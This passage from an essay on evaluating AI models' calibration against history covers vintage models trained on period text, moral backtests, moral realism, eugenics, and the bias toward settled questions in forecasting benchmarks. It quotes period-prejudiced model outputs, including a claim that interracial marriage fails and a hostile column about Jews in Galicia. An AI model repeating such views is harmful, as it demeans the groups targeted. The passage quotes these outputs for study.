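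All 18 historical models began as versions of Llama 3, which Meta trained on modern text and released in 2024. Qiu and colleagues then trained each one further on text from its century. The 13th-century model's training data therefore included text about abolition, women's suffrage and human rights. Its answer to a question about the relation between God and the king described how kings are viewed "in many monarchies", as a modern encyclopedia might.

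Modern influence also entered through the historical text. Another modern model, Mistral-7B, cleaned the documents, with instructions to translate old or foreign language into modern English. One sample, a Franciscan work dated 1269, is an English edition with a transcriber's note.

Qiu and colleagues found that the models were very similar across all nine centuries on some groups of values, such as moral foundations, and suggest that basic morality may have been fairly stable. The models' shared modern base seems the more likely explanation. Sturgeon and colleagues found in role-playing experiments that further training in a historical character changed a modern model's voice far more than its beliefs. Qiu and colleagues concede that their models had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values, and they trained a second set to improve on this.

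Newer vintage models are not built on modern ones, but no published study appears to have repeated the ProgressGym tasks with them. A series with one model per century would also be hard to build because so little text survives from before 1700. Qiu later studied whether chatbots entrench the beliefs their users already hold.

### What vintage models say about moral questions

*Time Machine Experiments* gave talkie, the model with a 1930 cutoff, unfinished sentences about moral issues. Twelve of these were adapted from a set of about 420 questions in long-running American opinion surveys, the oldest from 1936. Talkie called the death penalty for murder "justifiable" on the grounds that no punishment could be too severe for so dreadful a crime. It also called spanking a misbehaving child justifiable. It wrote that marriage between people of different races is "unsuccessful, because differences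 of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". Gallup polls found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958 and 94% in 2021.

The researchers sampled talkie's answers to each question repeatedly and chose one, preferring the position it took most often. A tester could instead count the samples on each side but, as with continental drift, the count might only show how common the view was.

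Talking to such a model affects what people today believe about the people of its time, although the researchers warn that it does not establish what those people believed. Nobody has shown that talkie represents the society of its time. In the researchers' experiment, 121 people talked to talkie and predicted its moral judgements. Their average rating of how much people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest and good fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. Among 119 people who did the same with GPT-5.5, it fell only from 5.54 to 5.39.

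Models in other languages also reproduce the attitudes in their sources. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", two of them continued in the style of a hostile newspaper column. The smaller one wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger imitated a demographic study and invented its figures, which put 700,000 foreign Jews in a province with 82,000 Jews in all. Given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, the larger model wrote a birth notice. These are single samples, and the hostile ones came from a prompt that named the topic, so they show that the models can produce such text but not how firmly they hold any view. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that a model trained on classical Chinese works reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy.

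Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's mention of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a misdated volume, but they note that social values leaked from later texts would be difficult to detect, because someone would have to elicit particular answers and judge them. For example, an approving remark about a woman doctor could come from a text from 1910 or 1960.

Talkie may also have picked up modern values in its chat training, where Levine and colleagues used Claude as a judge. Claude may have preferred replies that a modern reader would find acceptable. A tester could check this by putting the same moral questions to the original talkie and the chat version.

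Underwood and colleagues raise the related risk that a model obscures differences between the people it learned from. The Victorians had no single view of women's suffrage, for example, since Mill supported it and Ward opposed it.

### When the answer key is present opinion

Every test described so far compares a model's answers with what people later came to think. If a model with an 1890 cutoff gives a 90% probability that women should have the vote, it scores well because we agree with it. A good score may therefore show only that the model is good at predicting our opinions.

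The appearance of moral progress can arise even if opinion has no direction at all. Suppose a society's position on some scale of values takes a random step each century, with variance σ². The expected squared distance between its position in century t and its position today, in century T, is

(T − t) × σ²

The distance shrinks steadily as t approaches T. A historian in any century who looked back on such a society would therefore see its values moving, on average, towards the historian's own. ProgressGym's Predict task has the same problem, since answers score higher the closer they are to the values of later centuries, whatever direction values took.

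Training a model to match present opinion would do more harm than using that opinion for a single test. Evans proposed that models learn good judgement from historical data. On moral questions, this would indirectly teach a model to reach today's opinion, which is the entrenchment that Qiu and colleagues set out to prevent.

### Convergence as evidence of moral truth

The objection loses force if later moral opinion tends to be closer to the truth. This assumes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Michael Huemer, an American realist philosopher, made the case in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016). His argument runs roughly as follows:

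1. Over several centuries, societies with different cultures have moved towards broadly liberal values. They have rejected slavery, torture and wars of conquest, and extended political rights to more people.
2. These changes cover many separate issues but share a theme, which is equal respect for persons.
3. Inherited instincts and traditions do not explain the changes, because they favour one's own group and its existing hierarchy.
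4. The best explanation is that some people manage to see past the prejudices of their time to moral truths, and others gradually follow.

Huemer was answering philosophers who use evolution to debunk moral beliefs. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection gave people values that helped them survive and reproduce, whether or not those values were true, so it would be a coincidence if they matched moral facts. Huemer's reply works against the simplest version of her argument, since it is hard to see how natural selection could have turned so many countries against slavery within a century or two.

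These changes in opinion could have had other causes. Jeroen Hopster, a Dutch philosopher, replied to Huemer in 2020 that trade and technology made societies more alike, that people learned from disasters such as wars, and that large societies need rules that let strangers cooperate. None of these explanations requires moral facts. People also revise their views to make them consistent, which Hopster thinks can happen even if there is no moral truth to discover.

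The main weakness in Huemer's argument is that the societies did not change independently. Britain used treaties and its navy to suppress other countries' slave trades. Japanese women won the vote in 1945 under American occupation. By the formula for related claims in the section on continental drift, 100 countries with a correlation of 0.5 between their changes count for about as much as two independent ones. The 0.5 is invented, but any large correlation would have a similar effect.

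Historians disagree about whether moral argument caused even the best-known change, Britain's turn against slavery. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery as its Caribbean plantations became less valuable. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament ended it. If Drescher is right, self-interest does not explain abolition, and moral arguments probably mattered. That supports Huemer but does not establish his conclusion, since people can also make sacrifices for mistaken moral beliefs.

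Many philosophers deny that there are moral facts of the kind Huemer describes. Expressivists hold that "slavery is wrong" expresses an attitude instead of describing a fact. J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics* (1977) that moral claims are meant to describe facts, but that no such facts exist, so all the claims are false. On his view, a perfectly calibrated model would assign zero probability to both "slavery is wrong" and "slavery is morally permissible".

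### Eugenics and a test built in 1925

Eugenics was a movement to improve the human population by controlling who had children. In the 1920s it had wide support among scientists, politicians and reformers. *Our Century*, a selection from the archive of the American magazine The Nation, includes a December 1921 passage by W. R. Inge, the dean of St Paul's Cathedral in London. Inge complained that civilisation was "sterilizing the good stocks and encouraging the multiplication of the bad", and asked readers to give up some comfort for the sake of eugenics. The magazine's readers did not ignore injustice; five months earlier it had published Walter White's report on the white mob that attacked the Black district of Tulsa.

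Indiana passed the first American compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and more than 30 states eventually had one. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one. Doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people under these laws. Opinion turned against the laws after the Nazis sterilised about 400,000 people and as geneticists rejected the science behind eugenics. Virginia repealed its law in 1974.

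Critics had published arguments against eugenics by 1925, as others had against slavery by 1780. In *Eugenics and Other Evils* (1922), the English writer G. K. Chesterton argued that nobody was competent to decide who was unfit, and that the rich would use eugenic laws against the poor.

Suppose a tester in 1925 listed ten moral claims that respectable opinion accepted, including that the state may sterilise people it judges unfit to have children. Suppose also that opinion has not changed on the other nine. A conformist model gives 95% to all ten claims, while a dissenting model gives 10% to the claim about sterilisation and 95% to the rest. The table gives their Brier scores, where lower is better.

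| Model | Marked in 1925 | Marked today |
|---|---|---|
| Conformist | 0.003 | 0.093 |
| Dissenter | 0.083 | 0.003 |

The 1925 tester would have concluded that the dissenter was badly overconfident on one question and would have preferred the conformist.

A careful tester might have left out the claim about eugenics. Vickers's standard for a settled claim requires near-unanimous agreement in a large and diverse community, and eugenics never had that, since the Catholic Church and many others opposed it. But a tester that strict would also have to leave out many moral claims we now treat as obvious.

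Following the trend would not have helped either. Many reformers of the 1920s saw eugenics as the next step after public health and universal schooling, and some campaigners for women's suffrage supported it. Huemer can call eugenics a temporary departure from the liberal trend because we now know that it ended. Someone in 1925 could not have known that, and we can't tell which of our own moral views are temporary. The philosopher Evan Williams argued in 2015 that nearly every past society did serious wrongs that most of its members did not recognise, so ours probably does too.

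The method suggested for scientific theories, following up every claim in an old source, would also work on a 1925 ethics textbook. But it would measure only how often opinion changed, and calling that an error rate would assume that today's opinions are correct.

### Scoring the response to arguments

People can also reach the right verdict for reasons that few people now accept. Catholic opposition to sterilisation rested partly on doctrines that also forbid contraception. A test that scores only the verdict gives this opposition the same score as Chesterton's warning about the poor. A test could instead score how a model responds to arguments, which doesn't depend on later opinion about the verdict.

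A tester could take a model with an 1860 cutoff and ask for the probability that women who own property should have the vote. The tester would then show it one of two arguments:

- **Sound:** Those who pay taxes should have a say in how Parliament spends them. Women who own property pay taxes. So they should have the vote.
- **Flawed:** Those who serve in the army should have a say in how Parliament spends taxes. Women who own property pay taxes. So they should have the vote.

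The sensitivity to reasons is the difference between the two responses:

S = p(after the sound argument) − p(after the flawed argument)

If the model's confidence rises from 0.20 to 0.45 after the sound argument, the model appears to respond to the reasoning. But if the flawed argument also raises it to 0.40, S is only 0.05, and most of the increase came from seeing any text in favour. The tester should repeat the test with arguments against women's suffrage, because a model that responds only to arguments for the winning side may have learned which side won.

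Another test that needs no later verdict is to compare a model's answers on similar cases. In *The Selling of Joseph*, Sewall noted that New Englanders grieved for relatives held captive in North Africa while they themselves enslaved Africans. A tester could ask a model how likely it is that enslaving an English sailor in Algiers is wrong, then ask the same about an African in Boston. If the answers are 95% and 30%, the model has to justify the gap with a relevant difference, such as a claim that the African was captured in a just war. The tester can check that claim because it is about facts.

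Both methods have limits. A model could be perfectly consistent and accept both enslavements. Good reasoning can also support a bad policy. In *Buck v. Bell*, Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that a state that can ask its best citizens to die in war can ask for a smaller sacrifice from others, and that the principle behind compulsory vaccination also covers sterilisation. A model that followed these arguments might well have moved towards eugenics. The argument for suffrage is valid, but it gives someone who rejects its first premise no reason to change their mind. Deciding which premises deserve belief would again require an answer key.

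Many moral arguments rest on factual premises that have since been tested. Opponents of abolition predicted that freed people would revolt or refuse to work. When emancipation came to the British Caribbean in 1834, there was no general revolt. Sugar production later fell sharply in Jamaica but not in Barbados. Holmes's opinion in Buck v. Bell assumed that Carrie Buck, her mother and her baby daughter were all mentally deficient, but the daughter later made her school's honour roll. A tester can score a model's probabilities for such claims as for any other historical question. A model that gave a low probability to the factual case for sterilisation in 1925 would deserve credit whatever the moral truth is.

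### What the score means on different views of ethics

What a good score on a moral backtest shows depends on what moral claims are and on why opinion changed.

| View | What a probability for "slavery is wrong" means | What agreement with later opinion measures |
|---|---|---|
| There are moral truths, and opinion moves towards them | Confidence in a fact | Truth, with errors in the answer key |
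| There are moral truths, but opinion changes for other reasons | Confidence in a fact | Prediction of opinion only |
| Moral truth is relative to a society | Confidence about that society's standards | Truth for the later society, but only prediction for the earlier one |
| Moral claims express attitudes | Strength of an attitude, or nothing | Prediction of opinion only |
| All moral claims are false | Should always be zero | Prediction of opinion only |

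A moral backtest tests calibration on moral truth in the ordinary sense only under Huemer's position, the first in the table. Even then, the tester would need to estimate how many current opinions are wrong, and the model would probably share some of those errors, as in medicine.

Sensitivity to reasons can be measured on all of these views, although its meaning differs. A realist follows good arguments to find moral truths, while an expressivist follows them to make their attitudes coherent and informed. Mackie would reject every conclusion about what is right or wrong, but he could still value the checks on consistency and factual premises.

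Predicting opinion is also possible on every view, but the question has to name a population and a date, just as a question about a future Supreme Court ruling does. For a model with a 1925 cutoff, "Will Virginia allow compulsory sterilisation?" has the answer "yes" for 1935 and "no" for 1985. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 90% for 1935 and 20% for 1985 would have forecast very well, but we couldn't infer from either number whether it thought sterilisation was wrong.

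## Whether settled questions resemble the ones still open

All of these tests score a model on questions that people eventually answered, but users want to know how far to trust it on questions that are still open. Even if the model cannot know the outcomes and every label in the answer key is right, a good score carries over to open questions only if, at each level of stated confidence, the model's right answers are as likely as its wrong ones to be on questions that get settled. Nobody can check this directly without the answers to the open questions.

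### An example with 100 questions

A hypothetical model gives 80% confidence to its answer on each of 100 questions that people disputed in 1990. Of these, 40 have since been settled, and the model was right on 36. If we could also look up the truth about the other 60, we might find that the model was right on 42.

| Questions | Number | Model right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 40 | 36 | 90% |
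| Still open | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| All | 100 | 78 | 78% |

A tester can see only the first row, which covers the settled questions. The model was right 90% of the time there when it gave 80% confidence, so the tester reports that it is underconfident and may advise users to read its 80% as 90%. That advice would mislead them on the open questions, where 80% confidence corresponds to 70% accuracy.

The two rates differ because right answers settled more often than wrong ones. Of the 78 questions the model got right, 36 settled (46%). Of the 22 it got wrong, 4 settled (18%). Let k be the first of these rates divided by the second, which is about 2.54 here. By Bayes's rule,

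odds of being right on settled questions = k × odds of being right on all questions

The overall odds are 78 to 22, or about 3.55 to 1. Multiplying by 2.54 gives 9 to 1, or 90%. A tester who knows only that 36 of 40 settled answers were right and that 60 questions are open can work out what each value of k would imply.

| k | Share right on the open questions |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% |
| 1 | 90% |
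| 2 | 76% |
| 2.54 | 70% |
| 5 | 47% |

Two models can get the same backtest result on settled questions even if one is almost always right on open questions and the other does worse than a coin toss.

There is reason to expect k to be above 1, because evidence that leads a model to the right answer also persuades specialists and so settles the question. Where the published evidence is misleading, the model and the specialists may both go wrong, and the dispute can last for decades. But k can also be below 1. In mathematics, a single counterexample refutes a false conjecture, while a true one may go unproved for centuries. A model that gave every conjecture an 80% chance of being true might then do worse on the settled ones than on the open ones, because a larger share of the settled ones would be false.

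### Questions that can end early only one way

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, measured one form of this effect in questions about whether something will happen before a deadline. Such a question can end early only if the event happens, because a "no" can't be confirmed until the deadline. He simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. When he scored only the questions that had ended by some intermediate date, the forecaster's probabilities looked too low. The error disappeared only when every deadline had passed.

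He found the same effect in real forecasts from Metaculus. Of 2,018 questions with known outcomes in August 2024, only 35 had deadlines still to come. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 made events look 1.47 percentage points more frequent for the same forecasts. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one test set for language models and 10% in another were settled early in this way.

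Claims that something exists, such as a new particle or life on another planet, are also easier to settle as true than as false, because one discovery proves them but a failed search seldom settles the question.

Lehmann's remedy is to score only questions whose deadlines have passed. Scientific disputes have no deadlines, so the tester has to set one, for example by asking whether most specialists will accept a claim by 2020. Every question then has an outcome. But a "no" can mean either that the claim was refuted or that it is still in dispute, so the test measures how well the model predicts what specialists will accept.

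### Lists written at the time

Following up a list compiled at the time avoids the problem with Laudan's hand-picked theories, and it works for other questions too. Questions written afterwards often hint at their answers. Paleka and colleagues cite one, from a set generated from news reports, about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. They estimate that over 90% of the questions in that set are similarly overspecific, and even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly.

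Medicine has suitable older lists of open questions. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a collection of unsolved biomedical questions for testing AI systems, draws partly on bodies that formally declare questions open. They include the James Lind Alliance, which brings patients and clinicians together to rank research priorities, and NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. A tester could take the lists that such bodies published 15 years ago and check what became of every question.

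In *Investing in updating* (2005), French, McDonald and colleagues took all 377 complete reviews in one 1998 issue of Cochrane's database and looked for them again in 2002. Fourteen had been withdrawn and one split, leaving 362 to examine. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed 682 reviews from 2010. By June 2017, Cochrane had published updates with a new search for 293 of them (43%). Of these, 204 combined trial results on their main outcome, and the conclusion had changed in eight.

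That is a change rate of about 4%, whereas Vladika and colleagues found that the verdict changed for a third of the questions Cochrane had reviewed more than once. Their count includes every move to or from "not enough information" and isn't limited to seven years, which probably explains much of the difference. Neither figure covers reviews that nobody updated, of which there were 389 in the 2010 group. Those reviews may have gone without an update because no new trials had appeared or because the reviewers had moved on to other work.

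An older list will also contain many questions that stayed open. *Cochrane systematic reviews as a source of information for practice and trials* examined 852 new or updated reviews from the year to January 2011. In 58% of them, the reviewers concluded that the evidence was too weak to support or refute using the intervention.

Taking the questions from an old list doesn't settle the ones still open, but it does show the tester how many there are. The list also reflects its makers' preferences. A priority list contains questions that somebody thought researchers could answer, and funders may then pay for studies of those questions, so they may settle more often than disputes that nobody listed.

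### Keeping the open questions in the count

A tester who counts the open questions can report a range, as with the untested biomedical claims. In the example, the range runs from 36% to 96%, which is too wide to be useful.

To narrow it, a tester could group the questions by features known at the start, such as the cost of a decisive study. Suppose half of the 100 questions needed only a laboratory experiment and half needed a study lasting decades. Thirty laboratory questions settled, and the model was right on 28 of them. Ten of the others settled, and the model was right on eight. Applying each group's rate to its open questions gives

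20 × 28/30 + 40 × 8/10 ≈ 50.7

which is 84% of the 60 open questions. This is better than the 90% from the plain backtest but still well above the true 70%, because within each group the right answers were more likely to settle. The correction removes only the part of the selection effect that the tester can explain with the recorded features.

Mathematics provides an example of counting open questions properly. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* covers conjectures that its researchers found on Wikipedia in 2014 and checked again in 2020. Averaging the time to solution over the solved ones alone would have made conjectures look easier than they are. The researchers used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool in medical statistics, which counts an unsolved conjecture as open up to its present age:

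share still open at age t = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

There is one factor for each age, up to t, at which someone solved a conjecture. In each factor, n is the number of conjectures known to be open just before that age, and d is the number solved at that age. The estimated half-life was about 100 years, so about 7% of conjectures would settle within ten years, and about half of those posed in 1930 would have settled by now.

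AI Impacts warns that various biases probably distort this figure. For example, the list comes from what Wikipedia's editors remembered in 2014, so it lacks minor conjectures that were solved quickly and then forgotten. The estimator also gives only the number of questions that settle, so a tester would need other evidence about whether the model is right on those still open.

Establishing that a question is still open also takes work. *OpenBioRQ* first judged this from how each source described its question, and that method labelled none of them as answered. Its creator then switched to looking for follow-up studies. A later check of 657 of the hardest questions found no answers, but it could not detect answers in clinical guidelines, and nobody has measured how many others it missed.

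### Early and late settlements

Questions that took 40 years to settle probably resemble today's open ones more than those that took five do. Suppose the answers a model gave with 80% confidence were right 95% of the time on questions that settled in their first decade, 90% in their second and 85% in their third. It would then be reasonable to expect less than 85% on those still open. This extrapolation needs enough questions in each decade to show a trend. No published study appears to have tried it on a model's confidence in disputed claims.

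The comparison also misleads when questions can end early in only one way. Suppose a perfect forecaster gives a 30% chance to each of 100 claims that researchers will demonstrate some effect within ten years. They demonstrate 30 of the effects, 15 of them in the first five years. All 15 claims settled early come true, so the forecaster looks badly underconfident on them. Of the other 85, 15 come true, or 18%, so the forecaster looks overconfident on those, even though the forecasts were equally good in both groups. A tester should therefore make this comparison only for disputes that either side could have won at any time.

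### From one field to another

It would be easier to believe that calibration on settled questions predicts calibration on open ones if calibration in physics predicted calibration in medicine and law. The evidence so far is discouraging, since Shlyakhter's correction for physicists' error bars would still have left population forecasts far too confident.

A model's calibration can depend on the type of question, even when the subject stays the same. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a test built from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. On questions about whether an advance would happen by a given date, all six models scored near chance, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.16 and 0.31. On multiple-choice questions about which of four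 technical approaches would succeed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ECE of 0.022 and GPT-5.4 had 0.033, while the other four models were at 0.2 or above. A test with only the multiple-choice questions would have missed those two models' poorer calibration on the date questions.

Part of the difference comes from how Wu and colleagues wrote the yes-or-no questions. They created the false claims by altering published results, for example by raising the strength of an electromagnetic shield from about 70 decibels to 75. Even an expert could hardly have forecast which figure a future paper would report, so poor scores on these questions are weak evidence about how a model would do on a dispute between two theories. Wu and colleagues also started from advances that succeeded, so none of the questions come from research programmes that failed.

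Mixed question sets have a similar weakness if one subject dominates. Paleka and colleagues point out that 3,353 of the 6,402 questions in ForecastBench, a widely used forecasting test, concern security and defence, and only 259 concern science and technology. A good average on such a set is weak evidence that a model forecasts well in science.

### Forecasts frozen now

A tester can also record a model's answers today and wait for the questions to settle. The model can't have seen the outcomes, and the full list of questions exists before any of them settle.

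CUSP includes a "time capsule" of questions that are still open. One asks for the highest superconducting temperature that anyone will have reported by December 2027. Others ask about global carbon dioxide emissions in 2027 and whether a model that isn't a transformer (the design behind most current language models) will top a particular leaderboard by December 2028. Wu and colleagues chose questions that an authoritative source can settle. Until then, they use the models' answers only to study how consistent and confident the models are and how much they agree with one another.

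One question from the time capsule has been settled. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI systems that operate computers, was 79.6%, and the models had to predict when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than any of them had predicted. Wu and colleagues present this as further evidence that models expect progress to come later than it does. But the result is an instance of Lehmann's bias, since a question that settles within about a month can hardly show any error except predicting too late, and the questions on which models were too optimistic are still open.

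The 200 astronomy questions that Mao froze on 17 August 2026 avoid this problem because they have a fixed end date. Four question-generating methods supplied 50 each. Mao has committed to waiting until at least 2031 to search for papers published from 2027 to 2030. The window opens four and a half months after the freeze, which keeps out papers that were already on their way to publication. Mao also published a digital fingerprint of the files so that any later edit would be detectable.

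The count includes questions that astronomers ignore, under a separate label. Mao cautions that being ignored doesn't make a question bad, since the telescope needed to answer it may be late. Low agreement between human raters remains a problem, and Mao's plan allows a second set of labels if a more reliable one exists by then. The 200 questions come without probabilities, but a tester could ask current models how likely each underlying claim is to be supported or refuted by the end of 2030. After 2027, leakage will be harder to avoid.

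Some frozen tests avoid the selection problem by asking about outcomes that always become known. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask models to predict which papers will collect the most citations or win awards. Every paper has a citation count on any given date, so no question stays open. They call the test "semi-verifiable" because citations and awards are imperfect measures of an idea's quality. A tester who used citations to judge scientific claims would avoid the selection problem but have a much worse answer key.

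Frozen forecasts by people may also be exaggerated, which makes them a doubtful benchmark for a model on questions without a fixed date. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that forecasters who are paid when an event happens, and who prefer money sooner, do best by overstating its chance. If someone believes that an event has a 50% chance, including a 20% chance of happening early, and values an early payment 50% more than a late one, that person does best under the Brier score by stating about 55%. Hoga and Lehmann also found strong evidence of such exaggeration in data from a forecasting tournament.

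### The hundred conjectures

The conjecture study by Khaitan and colleagues is a completed forward test. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra stated its probabilities on 12 August 2026 and later solved nine of the 87 problems that counted. The researchers excluded the other 13, eight because someone had already solved them and five because they were unclear or left out a condition.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
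|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

If the model's stated probabilities had been right, it would have solved about 54 problems. It was overconfident in every band, but it did better where it was more confident, solving four (24%) of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance and five (7%) of the other 70. The exclusions hardly affect the Brier score, which is 0.346 with all 100 problems.

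The study could measure this only because it counted the failures. Judging by the band averages, the model had given the nine solved problems an average confidence of about 70%. Scoring only those problems would have shown about 70% confidence and 100% success, making the model look underconfident. Announcements of solved problems give the public roughly the same picture. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao describes AI's record as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

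These probabilities are the model's forecasts of its own success, and it could have been sure that a conjecture was true without being able to prove it. To test its judgement of truth, the researchers would have had to ask separately how likely each conjecture was to be true. So far, they could have scored those answers on only 12 of the 87 problems, nine solved by the model and three by others. Those 12 were probably among the easiest, so the selection problem would arise again. The model also chose the problems and kept only those it gave at least a 50% chance of solving, so the study has no data on lower probabilities.

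### Experts' confidence as the answer key

Researchers can also compare a model's confidence with that of experts, who express views on open questions as well as settled ones. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, labels many statements in its reports with low, medium, high or very high confidence, based on the strength of the evidence and how far specialists agree. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, collected 8,094 of these statements and asked models to supply the hidden labels for a sample of 300.

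| Who supplied the labels | Matched the experts |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Three college-educated people without climate expertise | 36.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% |
| Small classifier trained on the other statements | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |

Lacombe and colleagues attribute the jump with web search to better access to evidence. A simpler explanation is that the reports are online, with the label in brackets at the end of each statement, so a search can find the answer itself. The figures without search are more informative, though the reports may have been in the models' training data.

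Most models rated statements too confidently, especially those that the experts had labelled low or medium. Some of this comes from the scale, because any error on a "low" statement is upwards. The average error over all labels is better evidence of overconfidence. If low counts as 0 and very high as 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings were only 0.07 too high on average and Llama 3 70B's were 0.44 too high. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer made it more overconfident.

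Expert labels largely solve the selection problem, because testers don't have to wait for a claim to settle. They can show whether a model is more confident than specialists about open questions. But the labels are not probabilities, so a tester can't use them to tell whether a model's 80% should have been 60%. They also reflect the experts' mistakes. The physicists' error bars show that specialists can be systematically too sure, and a model that matched those specialists would be too sure as well.

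A tester could check the experts by tracing what happened to each claim in an older set of labels. Lacombe and colleagues also collected 1,053 ratings by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, which since 1971 has graded the evidence on possible causes of cancer. It rated coffee "possibly carcinogenic" in 1991 and moved it to "not classifiable" in 2016. Following every rating from, say, 1990 would show how often the agency later strengthened, weakened or kept its grades. That comparison would leave out ratings the agency never revisited, and a tester can't assume they are as reliable as the rest.
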